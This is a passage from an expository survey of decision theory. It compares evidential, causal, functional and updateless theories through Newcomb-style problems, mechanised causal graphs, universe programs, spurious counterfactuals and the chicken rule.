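If she is unsure whether she is intervening, she might average the two calculations, weighted by her confidence. She would then take both boxes only if she were more than 899/900 sure that she was intervening. Stern rejects this rule because an agent may be independent of one cause and not of another, which a single probability of intervening can't represent. For example, Moriah's wish for yellow skin might have nothing to do with iron but come from a weird obsession with Halloween, which also gets children ostracized at school.

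Schwarz objects to the whole approach. If the disposition fixes the act and the only errors are in the predictor's reading, the graph contains no possible intervention on the act. But the agent still has a decision to make, just as a robot does when its program determines its behaviour. Even when the act has independent causes, the agent may not choose them. For example, random electrical fluctuations in her muscles that sometimes make her take one box count as interventions in the technical sense.

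He also works through a problem that Stern had pointed out. Suppose an agent divides her confidence equally between two hypotheses. On one, the chance that she intervenes to smoke is 0.9 and so is the chance of cancer. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Each hypothesis treats the two events as independent. But if she conditions on intervening, her confidence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her probability of cancer rises from 0.5 to

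0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

She now has an evidential reason not to smoke, although she is certain that smoking and cancer are causally unconnected in the relevant way.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern proposes to repair this by counting a choice as genuine only if each option had the same chance beforehand. Both hypotheses must then give intervening to smoke a chance of 0.5, so intervening is not evidence for either, and the probability of cancer stays at 0.5. Stern doesn't claim to have shown that real choices are like this, and it is hard to believe that they are, given how much upbringing and character incline people towards one option. The proposal is also odd in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who trusts the predictor should be confident that her choice is not genuine, yet she is supposed to base her decision only on the unlikely case in which it is.

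These difficulties come from treating the intervention as an event that the agent might believe in. The do-operator is a rule for calculating with the tables, so it doesn't require that. An agent who is uncertain about the chances can avoid the spurious 0.82 by applying the rule under each hypothesis separately and averaging the results, weighted by her prior confidence in each hypothesis. Schwarz suggests dropping interventions and averaging over "the box is full" and "the box is empty", as David Lewis and Brian Skyrms did in their versions of CDT. With the 0.5 prior, this also gives $500,000 and $501,000. In a later post, however, Schwarz says Stern convinced him that doing without interventions is not so easy.

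So a deliberating agent may calculate as if her act were an intervention, whatever she believes about its causes. But then using do(D = d) in place of D = d is a choice between rules, which Glymour and Meek hoped to avoid. The case of a perfect predictor confirms that a disagreement about rules remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel holds that two-boxing is rational even when the prediction is certain to be accurate. Sobel and Stern could agree on every arrow and table in that case and still choose differently.

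Sometimes an intervention doesn't remove the unwanted evidence. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Such babies do better if smoking explains their weight than if a genetic condition does. Intervening to smoke can't change the baby's genes, but given the low weight, it is evidence against the condition. The same problem arises if she applies the do-operator and then conditions on the weight, because the weight is a common effect of smoking and the condition.

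### Whether an action can be a single node

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accept that causal graphs correct a serious fault in EDT, but they doubt that an action can be a node. They illustrate the fault with a case they call evidential blackmail. An artificial agent that trades stocks sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message exactly when either there is no scandal and the agent would pay $100 million on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this rule and asks for the money.

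An EDT agent pays because, given the message, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, and so sends the message whenever there is no scandal. On average, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

Soares and Fallenstein draw the problem with four nodes: the scandal, the researcher's choice, the agent's payment and its utility. A CDT agent using this graph refuses to pay, since paying has no influence on the scandal. The four steps above suggest a fifth node for the source code, with arrows to the researcher's choice and the payment. This node explains why an EDT agent pays. The scandal and the code are independent causes of the message, so they become correlated once the message arrives, as Muggsy's two genes do, and paying becomes evidence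 about the scandal. A CDT agent still refuses, because the intervention cuts the arrow from the code to the payment.

The objection to action nodes is that nothing in the physical world corresponds to "the agent's payment" as a basic item. A sufficiently detailed description would contain only transistors, or neurons, and the action would be a pattern in their behaviour. Someone has to draw a boundary around that pattern before cutting the arrows that lead into it, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for doing so. They also worry that a simple node leaves out relevant details. For example, if an agent might overheat and some actions take more computation than others, a model without the transistors may miss a risk that should affect the choice.

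Part of this worry applies to every causal graph. "Smokes" and "has the lesion" are also patterns in smaller things, and epidemiologists use such variables successfully. Such variables only need to meet MacDermott and colleagues' requirement that one can say how to measure them and how to set them. "The agent sends $100 million" meets that requirement too.

Overheating is harder to draw, and the right graph depends on when the computation happens. If carrying out an action takes a lot of computation, the analyst can add a temperature node, with an arrow from the action and an arrow to the payoff. But if the heat comes from working out which action to take, deliberation causes both the heat and the action. Intervening on the action then removes the arrow from deliberation to action, so the heat in the model is the same whichever action the agent takes. To account for this heat when comparing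 options, the analyst has to move the decision node back to the start of the deliberation, where the options are ways of thinking about the problem.

Adjustments of this kind don't settle how many action nodes a graph should have. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a CDT agent defects if each machine's action has its own node, and cooperates if a single node represents what the shared program does on both machines. Both kinds of node meet the requirement that one can say how to measure and set them, so whoever draws the graph has to decide which kind represents the agent's action.

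## Adding the agent's policy to the graph

MacDermott and colleagues draw both a node for the agent's act and a node for the rule that produces it, rather than choosing between them. EDT, CDT and FDT then become different calculations on nearly the same graph, which lets readers trace each of FDT's verdicts to a particular part of the theory.

### Mechanised graphs

A mechanised causal graph extends an ordinary causal Bayesian network by making its probability tables variables too. Each ordinary variable V gets an extra parent, its mechanism Ṽ, whose value is the table for V. Mechanisms can have arrows between them, so one table can depend on another.

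The mechanism of the decision D is a decision rule, D̃. An agent's policy is the set of her decision rules, one for each decision. The cases below contain only one decision, so D̃ is the whole policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the decision D and the prediction F still have arrows to the payoff U. The policy D̃ replaces the disposition that explained the correlation between D and F. D̃ has an arrow to D. It also has an arrow to F̃, the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor bases F on how the agent is set up to choose. Under F̃, the chance of a one-box prediction is 99% if D̃ is "take one box" and 1% if D̃ is "take both".

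An EDT agent's act is evidence about D̃ and therefore about the prediction, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to D. An agent who intervenes on D̃ changes both the act and the prediction, so she calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent.

The transparent version needs one more arrow, from F to D, because the agent sees what the predictor put in the box. D̃ then has two entries, one for a full box and one for an empty box.

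In the physical graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the source code is a common cause with an arrow to each player's policy. In the logical graph, intervening on the agent's policy changes how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her policy to her copy's.

### Six ways to calculate

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two choices. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a physical graph or intervenes in a logical graph. The second is whether she evaluates acts given her observations O, which they call updateful, or evaluates policies without conditioning on O, which they call updateless.

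| Theory | Quantity the agent maximizes | Newcomb | Transparent version, both boxes full | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ D, O] | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(D), O], physical graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(D), O], logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ D̃] | one box | one box | cooperate |
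| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)], physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)], logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

At one point the paper's text describes a CDT agent as taking one box in the transparent version, which contradicts the paper's table. The table is right, because the CDT formula conditions on the full box, and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more.

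FDT differs from CDT in being updateless and in using logical causation, and the table shows the effect of each separately. An updateless CDT agent takes one box in the transparent version, although she uses the same physical graph as an ordinary CDT agent, so updatelessness alone explains FDT's verdict there. She still defects against a copy, because neither player observes anything before choosing and updatelessness therefore makes no difference. FDT recommends cooperating with the copy because the logical graph has an arrow from one policy to the other. In the original Newcomb's problem, either change to CDT is enough to produce one-boxing.

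To be updateless, an agent must both evaluate policies and stop conditioning on observations. Suppose an agent evaluates policies but conditions on seeing a full box. Every policy that takes one box when the box is full yields $1,000,000, and every policy that takes both yields $1,001,000, so she takes both. If she stops conditioning, she has four policies to compare.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Calculation | Expected payoff |
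|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Both | Both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Both | One box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

EDT and CDT agents follow the third policy and expect $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues give this total, but their footnote has $1,000,000 in place of $1,001,000, which would make the total $10,990. Either agent would commit to the first policy beforehand if she could, and would then expect $990,010.

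A two-boxer can accept this arithmetic and still reject updateless CDT. When the agent faces the boxes, the policy that the predictor examined is already in the past, and an ordinary CDT agent holds past facts fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if committing to an act in advance is rational, so is acting as if one had committed to it. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, reject this and accept that the best choice before the prediction differs from the best choice after it. In the mechanised graph, the disagreement is about whether the agent may treat D̃ as hers to set, which the graph itself doesn't settle.

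### The two less familiar theories

Updateless EDT gives the same verdicts as FDT in all three cases and in evidential blackmail, the case of the researcher who finds out whether there is a scandal. An updateless EDT agent refuses to pay, because a policy of refusing loses far less on average. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories differ only in cases that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. If the lesion influences the agent's policy, then a policy of smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, so an updateless EDT agent refrains. An FDT agent smokes, because intervening on her policy does not change whether she has the lesion.

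Updateful FDT is less well defined. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between D̃ and D, since choosing an act should logically affect the agent's policy. Under their formula, an updateful FDT agent pays in evidential blackmail, as an EDT agent does, although they expect the two to differ. Setting D to "pay" also sets the policy to "pay", and the researcher then sends the message only if there is no scandal. Conditioning on the message therefore rules out the scandal, so the agent pays.

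She refuses only if she conditions on the message first and intervenes afterwards, keeping her updated probability of a scandal. Updateful FDT therefore needs a rule about the order. The order makes no difference for a CDT agent, because in a physical graph her act doesn't influence whether the message arrives.

Scott Garrabrant earlier proposed three distinctions, which would allow eight theories. The third is whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues merge this with the choice between physical and logical causation. They argue that the distinction makes no difference to an agent who conditions, because evidence about what she decides is also evidence about what similar agents decide.

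### When the transparent version is well defined

In some statements of the transparent problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will do, not what she would do if she saw a full box. Neal pointed out that an agent can then falsify any prediction by taking one box if she sees that box B is empty and both if she sees that it is full.

The graph for such a problem contains a cycle. The prediction must depend on the act to be accurate, and the act depends on the prediction because the agent sees the box. A Bayesian network can't contain both arrows. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the statistics alone already conflict, so backward causation isn't the source of the trouble. The story requires box B to be full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box, but box B is never full when this agent takes one box.

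One remedy, which they attribute to Christopher Meacham, is to ban such policies. This removes the contradiction but also rules out agents whom a decision theory should be able to evaluate. MacDermott and colleagues instead let an accurate prediction depend on D̃ and never on D. The usual rule meets this condition, because what the agent would do on seeing a full box is one entry in D̃. The arrows then run from policy to prediction to act, with no cycle, and every policy is consistent with any probabilities for the prediction given the policy. The agent who caused the contradiction now usually finds box B empty, takes it alone and gets nothing. Her expected payoff is the $10,010 in the last row of the table.

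Adding the agent's policy to the graph changes what the accuracy figure means. When box B is empty, the prediction is about what the agent would have done if she had seen it full, which her actual choice doesn't test. A record of past games therefore isn't enough to establish the predictor's accuracy for people who found the box empty. That would require examining their policies, which is easier if the players are programs.

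### The graphs drawn for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares use a node for the output of the agent's decision function when applied to her particular beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to the act and to the prediction, and an FDT agent intervenes on the node.

The transparent version needs two such nodes, one for the function's output on seeing box B full and one for its output on seeing it empty. The prediction depends on the first node, and the prediction determines which node controls the act. An FDT agent responds to an observation by intervening on the corresponding node rather than conditioning on the observation. Suppose she sees a full box, and let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty. Setting the "full" node to one box is worth $990,000 + $10 × q, and setting it to both is worth $10,010 + $990 × q, so one box is better for every q.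 When she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which box B was probably empty, even though she can see the million.

Each of these nodes corresponds to one entry in D̃. Choosing one entry at a time gives the same result as choosing a whole policy here, but it can fail when two entries have to change together. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to show an agent a red or green light, and she then raises a hand. The predictor pays $1,000,000 if it predicts that she would raise her left hand for both colours, $1,000 if it predicts her right hand for both, and nothing otherwise. If she sees red and expects that she would have raised her right hand for green, raising her left gets her nothing, so she raises her right. An agent choosing a whole policy would raise her left hand for both colours.

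The smoking lesion requires a different FDT graph from Newcomb's problem, because the decision function has no arrow to the cancer. To explain how the lesion affects smoking, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it determines whether the agent likes to smoke. The agent then has two possible decision functions, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion settles which one controls the act. An agent who likes smoking but doesn't know it finds that smoking beats refraining by $1,000 times her probability of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is contrived for an agent not to know her own desires, and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

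An updateless CDT agent can one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem on a physical causal graph, without logical causation. She takes one box because her policy influences the prediction, and she smokes because her policy doesn't influence the lesion. But if the predictor relies on a gene that influences her policy, her policy no longer influences the prediction, and she takes both boxes.

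Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the same kind of node to model a man in Damascus who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted, perfectly, whether he will stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city he chooses. If the man is a CDT agent, being confident that he will make either choice gives him a reason to make the other. In the FDT graph, one node determines both his location and Death's. An FDT agent dies whichever output he sets for that node, so he stays and saves the dollar.

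Levinstein and Soares don't give a general test for when to draw the arrow to the prediction. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death need not run a copy of the man's reasoning and may look him up in a reliable appointment book instead. They still draw the arrow, because what the book lists depends on what he would decide. In Newcomb's problem, they omit the arrow if the predictor relies only on eye colour, even if 99% of people with the agent's eye colour take both boxes. Both verdicts are plausible, but the predictor's track record alone can't explain the difference. Levinstein and Soares also acknowledge that FDT lacks a theory of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together.

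### Learning the effects of a logical intervention

An updateless CDT agent could in principle learn what she needs to know from an experiment that randomly assigns policies to similar agents. Nobody knows of such an experiment for logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues think that learning the effects of these interventions would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

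In some cases, an ordinary intervention further upstream has the same effect. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone who reprograms one player after the code has been copied should make it defect, but someone who writes the code that both will run should make them cooperate. Writing the shared code is an intervention on the common cause of both policies, so an experimenter could measure its effect by assigning source code to pairs of machines. This works only if the players have a common source. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and no experiment can change the sum to see whether both displays change.

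Later work has looked for questions about policies that can be answered without logical interventions. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes Newcomb's problem as a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random term. One variable is the decision theory a person follows, which has an arrow to the prediction because her theory might show in her body language or neural activity. Sjölander ranks theories by the average payoff if a policy-maker made everyone follow the same one, for example through education.

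Suppose the predictor is accurate enough that EDT followers take one box, while CDT followers take both. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when everyone switches from EDT to CDT. The switch gains each person x and costs Δ × z on average, so CDT does better if and only if

Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and these don't change with the theory people follow, Δ is zero and CDT is better by $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate about the followers of each theory, Δ is 0.98 and EDT is better by $979,000. A randomized trial of courses in decision theory could in principle estimate Δ. A policy-maker could use the result to decide which theory to teach, but a CDT agent already facing the boxes would still take both, for the same reason as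 before.

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT seldom needs to suppose anything logically impossible. An agent who supposes that the specific function she runs has a different output is supposing a mathematical falsehood. But she can instead suppose that whatever function she runs has a different output, which could be true because she might have run a different function. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this is enough to get FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

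Adding the agent's policy to the graph is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. If the agent supposes only that she runs a different function, her twin may still run the old one. She has to suppose that their common source was different, but this approach fails for cases like calculators that have no common source.

Kocurek accepts that the impossible supposition is harder to avoid for an artificial agent that knows its own source code and is certain it would run the same code whatever the output. He suggests that such an agent could reinterpret the terms in which it states the supposition and consider what would follow. He concedes that this replaces one problem with another, because somebody still has to say which reinterpretations are reasonable. He also suggests using machine learning to find which dependency graphs earn the most utility across typical problems. That might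 produce a useful graph, but the agent would have no independent reason to think the graph's arrows were correct.

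## Writing the problem as a program that calls the agent

Two calculators built independently agree on every sum, but a causal graph shows this dependence only if someone adds it by hand. If the whole situation is written as a program, an agent can work out from the code which other parts must give the same answer as the agent. The program also has an explicit slot for the agent, which is a subroutine that the rest of the code calls.

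### The universe program

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem in four lines:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

U is the universe program, which takes no input and returns a utility. A now stands for the agent rather than a box, and is a program that returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The second line puts $1,000 in the transparent box. The third line is the predictor, which runs the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent returns 1. The last line runs the agent again as the player and returns its winnings.

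To formalize another story, the analyst writes it as ordinary code, in the order in which things happen, and calls A() wherever the agent acts or someone reproduces its reasoning. With 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy becomes:

```
def U():
    mine = A()
    other = A()
    if mine == 1:
        return 1000000 if other == 1 else 0
    return 1001000 if other == 1 else 1000
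```

This is the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem, except that the variables have different names and the copy's move replaces the prediction. A reader can therefore check Lewis's claim that the two are one problem by going through the calculations line by line.

A different predictor requires different code. If the predictor goes only by eye colour, its line doesn't mention A(), so box2 is the same whatever the agent does and taking both boxes returns $1,000 more. In the transparent version, the agent needs an input that tells it what it sees:

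```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A("full") == 1 else 0
    seen = "full" if box2 > 0 else "empty"
    return box2 if A(seen) == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The predictor's line must call A on a particular input, because `seen` has no value until box2 has one. To predict the agent's actual choice, that line would have to call A(seen), and the program would not run because box2 and `seen` would each depend on the other, as in the causal graph's cycle.

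The predictor in all these programs is perfect. An accuracy of 99% needs some source of chance, or several universe programs weighted by probability.

### Why the agent looks for proofs

The idea of a universe program goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm, S, as a subroutine. When S returns an output, every program that calls S on the same input receives that output. Dai called the effects of this the computational consequences of the choice. A program that calls a different subroutine, S′, is also affected if S′ always returns what S returns. Dai called these effects logical consequences and left finding them to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

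Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced this subroutine with a search for formal proofs. The agent A knows its own source code and that of U, so it is uncertain only about what follows from the code. A cannot simply run U to find out, because U calls A, which would run U again, and neither would ever finish.

The agent could avoid this regress by replacing each call to A() with 1 and running the result, then doing the same with 2. In the four-line program, 1 gives $1,000,000 and 2 gives $1,000. Slepnev concedes that proofs add little when the calls are so easy to find. But *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) gives a version of the problem in which the predictor's line calls agent2(), a program that returns the same output as the agent but need not otherwise resemble it. An agent that replaces only the calls to itself treats agent2() as fixed and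 finds that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as CDT does. An agent that can prove that the two programs return the same output finds that taking one box is worth $1,000,000.

For this reason, Nesov advises against passing the agent's action to U as a parameter. That would draw attention to one way the choice affects the payoff and away from the prediction, which matters just as much.

It may seem odd that an agent could control a program that has no parameters, since the code already fixes what U returns. Nesov's answer is that the agent doesn't know what U returns, but it can make statements about its own action true by acting. In Newcomb's problem it proves two statements:

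A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000

A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000.

The arrow is the ordinary "if" of logic, so a statement of this form is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the agent returns 1, the first statement determines the payoff, and the second is true merely because its first part is false.

The agent needs its own source code to prove anything about itself. A program can't contain its whole source as text, because the text would have to be longer than itself. The usual solution is quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program contains a template of its code with a gap, and it fills the gap with a copy of the template to produce the complete source. A general theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

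Slepnev's 2010 agent searches every proof up to some maximum length for statements of the form A() = a ⇒ U() = u, then takes the action with the highest u. This works even though the agent is reasoning about actions it won't take. Suppose it found a proof that taking both boxes leads to $2,000,000. It would then take both boxes, making the first part of the statement true, so U would have to return $2,000,000. U never returns that much, so no such proof exists if the proof system proves only truths. The agent may find false-looking statements with low utilities, but it ignores them because it has also found one with a utility of $1,000,000.

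### Spurious counterfactuals

The agent loses that protection if it relies on the first proof it finds about each action. Suppose it proves that A() ≠ 1. Then it can also prove A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 0, or the same statement with any other number, because the first part is false. If it accepts 0 as the payoff for one-boxing, it compares $0 for one box with $1,000 for both and takes both, which makes A() ≠ 1 true. The statement about one-boxing is a spurious counterfactual, meaning that it is provable only because the agent doesn't take one box.

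For some agents, a proof of A() ≠ 1 must exist. Let S now be the agent's proof system, for example Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent has an oracle that reports whether S proves a given statement. For each action, it asks the oracle about possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first that S proves. It starts with $0 for one box and $1,000 for both boxes.

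1. Suppose S proves A() ≠ 1.
2. Then S also proves A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 0, so the agent records $0 for one box.
3. S proves A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000 from the code of U, so the agent records $1,000 for both boxes.
4. The agent therefore returns 2, and A() ≠ 1 is true.

These steps show that if S proves A() ≠ 1, then A() ≠ 1. They use only the code of U and A, so S can prove this implication too. Löb's theorem states that a system that proves "if p is provable, then p" also proves p. So S proves A() ≠ 1, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

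This argument adapts one from *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) for a simpler case, usually called the 5-and-10 problem. One action yields 5 and the other yields 10, there is no predictor, and the agent takes the 5. Benson-Tilsen attributes the failure to the agent's knowledge of its own search. Step 2 goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent will act on it", which S can prove only if it can also prove which proof the agent would find first.

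*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that an agent can make this mistake by trusting a proof from another program. The universe pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent checks a proof supplied by a program Q, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the statement "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X and gives it to the agent. If X is provable, Q finds the proof and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. X is then true, because its claim about other actions holds vacuously when the agent doesn't take them. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent does take action 1 and gets 5. The proofs are all valid, so an agent can't avoid this mistake just by checking its proofs for errors.

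### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 agent blocks spurious counterfactuals with a rule that he credits partly to Nesov. The agent, which again has an oracle for what S proves, works in three steps.

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves A() = a ⇒ U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

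The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. The proof that this agent takes one box has two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000.

*Proof.* Both follow from the code of U alone. If A() = 1, the third line sets box2 to 1,000,000 and the last line returns it. If A() = 2, the third line sets box2 to 0 and the last line returns 1,000 + 0.

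**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then it proves no other utility for either action.

*Proof.* Suppose S proves A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 42. By Lemma 1, it also proves A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000. U can't return both numbers, so S proves A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule then makes the agent take an action that S has proved it will not take. So S has proved something false, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound. The same argument works for action 2.

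If S is sound, the first step never applies, the second step finds exactly $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the third step returns 1. The same proof shows that the agent cooperates in the dilemma against a copy.

The agent can't follow this proof itself, because the proof uses Lemma 2, which S can't prove. Lemma 2 implies that S is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent's choice of one box depends on this limitation. If S could prove that the agent takes one box, it could also prove A() ≠ 2, and the chicken rule would make the agent take both.

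Benson-Tilsen has several doubts about the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and nobody has shown that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to an agent that works with probabilities. The natural counterpart is to immediately take any action with probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may give those actions only an infinitesimal probability.

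### Limiting the search or fixing its order

The chicken rule has two main alternatives. One is the limit on proof length in Slepnev's 2010 agent, which also needs no oracle. But the limit has to be high enough for the agent to find the proof about the best action, and nothing in U specifies how high that is. Slepnev calls the limit a "magic constant" and says he and Nesov turned to oracles largely to get rid of it.

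His 2012 post describes how a search can go wrong by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before paying the 10. The genuine proof that getting the 10 is better becomes longer, while the spurious proof in favour of the 5 stays about the same length because it can ignore that calculation. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof.

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012), whose title uses Slepnev's username, proposes a related search. The agent looks for lower bounds of the form A() = a ⇒ U() ≥ u until its time runs out, then takes the action with the highest bound. In Newcomb's problem it eventually proves that one-boxing yields at least $1,000,000. The action it takes must then really yield at least that much, and only one-boxing does. A reader suggested that the agent could stop sooner if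 it also proved upper bounds and acted once the ranges for the two actions no longer overlapped. This version also needs the chicken rule, because an agent that proves A() ≠ 1 early on can conclude that one-boxing yields exactly $0 and take both boxes.

The other alternative is to choose the search order carefully. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, it goes through a list of utilities and records the first one it can prove, as in the Löb argument above. He shows that its choice depends only on the first utility on each list and on what each action would actually yield. In Newcomb's problem, his theorem gives these results.

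| First utility checked for one box | First utility checked for both | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | both boxes | It proves spuriously that one box yields $0 |
| $1,000 | $0 | one box | It proves spuriously that both boxes yield $0 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | one box | Both of its proofs are genuine |

In the second row the agent takes the right action for a bad reason, so its success on this problem isn't evidence that it reasons well. The safe method, shown in the third row, is to check the best possible utility first for every action. If S proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would record the best possible utility for that action, which would give it a reason to take it. This has the same effect as the chicken rule.

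Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind. Suppose the first utility on action A's list is lower than a utility that action B might yield. Then in some cases the agent never takes A, however good it is. He concludes that playing chicken is "the only way to win", but the result covers only agents that have an oracle, know their own search order and record a single utility for each action.

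Soares and Fallenstein use the same best-first order for their version of UDT in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. In their Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of the agent, exploiting the other player is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting yields 3 and finds none. It then looks for a proof that cooperating yields 2, finds one, and cooperates.

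They point out that the method fails when someone uses it to evaluate a different agent. Consider a program that always returns "low", in a universe that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". The evaluator can prove that the program never returns "medium", so it can prove that returning "medium" would yield 3. If it checks "medium" before "high", it picks "medium" as the best action. The agent can evaluate its own options safely only because it would act on any such mistake.

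A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested avoiding false conditions by giving each copy of the agent a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random, so that every action has a nonzero probability. This works in Newcomb's problem if the player and the predictor's copy are always replaced together, but not if they are replaced independently. If the chance of replacement is 1% and the unaltered agent takes both boxes, the predictor's copy takes one box with probability 0.005 whatever the player does. One-boxing is then worth $5,000 and two-boxing $6,000, so the agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. Slepnev objected that shared randomness is unrealistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma.

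### What the agent can and cannot prove

On a causal graph, the analyst decides how many nodes represent the agent's action. In a universe program, the agent is located wherever the code provably returns the same output as A(), even if that code is in another programming language. Two independently written agents can therefore count as one. But the analyst still has to decide what to write on the predictor's line. Writing A() there assumes that the predictor reproduces the agent's reasoning exactly, which is often the point in dispute.

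The approach also assumes that the link between action and payoff is easy to prove. In Newcomb's problem the proof takes two lines and doesn't depend on how the agent works. If agent2() always matches the agent but S can't prove it, Slepnev's agent can't use the match and may have to give up at the second step. The same kind of problem can arise when a predictor has less computing power than the agent, or when a second player has different code or payoffs. It can also arise when a predictor is merely similar to the agent, because S can't derive a high rate of agreement from the code of a single deterministic case.

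Even when the agent finds a proof for every action, the proofs may not describe what the actions would really lead to. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example with two short programs, a universe and an agent. The universe returns 5 for action 2. For action 1, it returns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

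The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, even though action 1 seems to be worth 10, since almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic proved that action 1 yields 10, the agent would take action 1. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the agent does this, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, then arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0, so the agent rejects action 1.

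The chicken rule doesn't help here, because Peano arithmetic never proves that the agent won't take action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 doesn't look suspicious either, since it is short and doesn't start from a proof that the agent will do something else. Some researchers had hoped to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs, and this example counts against that approach. Slepnev objected to such tests more generally, because he could adjust the proof system to lengthen some proofs and make the agent repeat the same mistakes.

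## Translating the program into provability logic

The proofs about Slepnev's agents use very little of the programs' code. They use only statements such as "the agent returns 1" and "the universe returns 10", the connectives of ordinary logic, and claims that something is provable. Slepnev later rewrote his agent using only these, and Fallenstein based general definitions of agents and decision problems on that version. Readers can then work out what an agent does in a given problem by filling in a short table instead of inventing a new proof.

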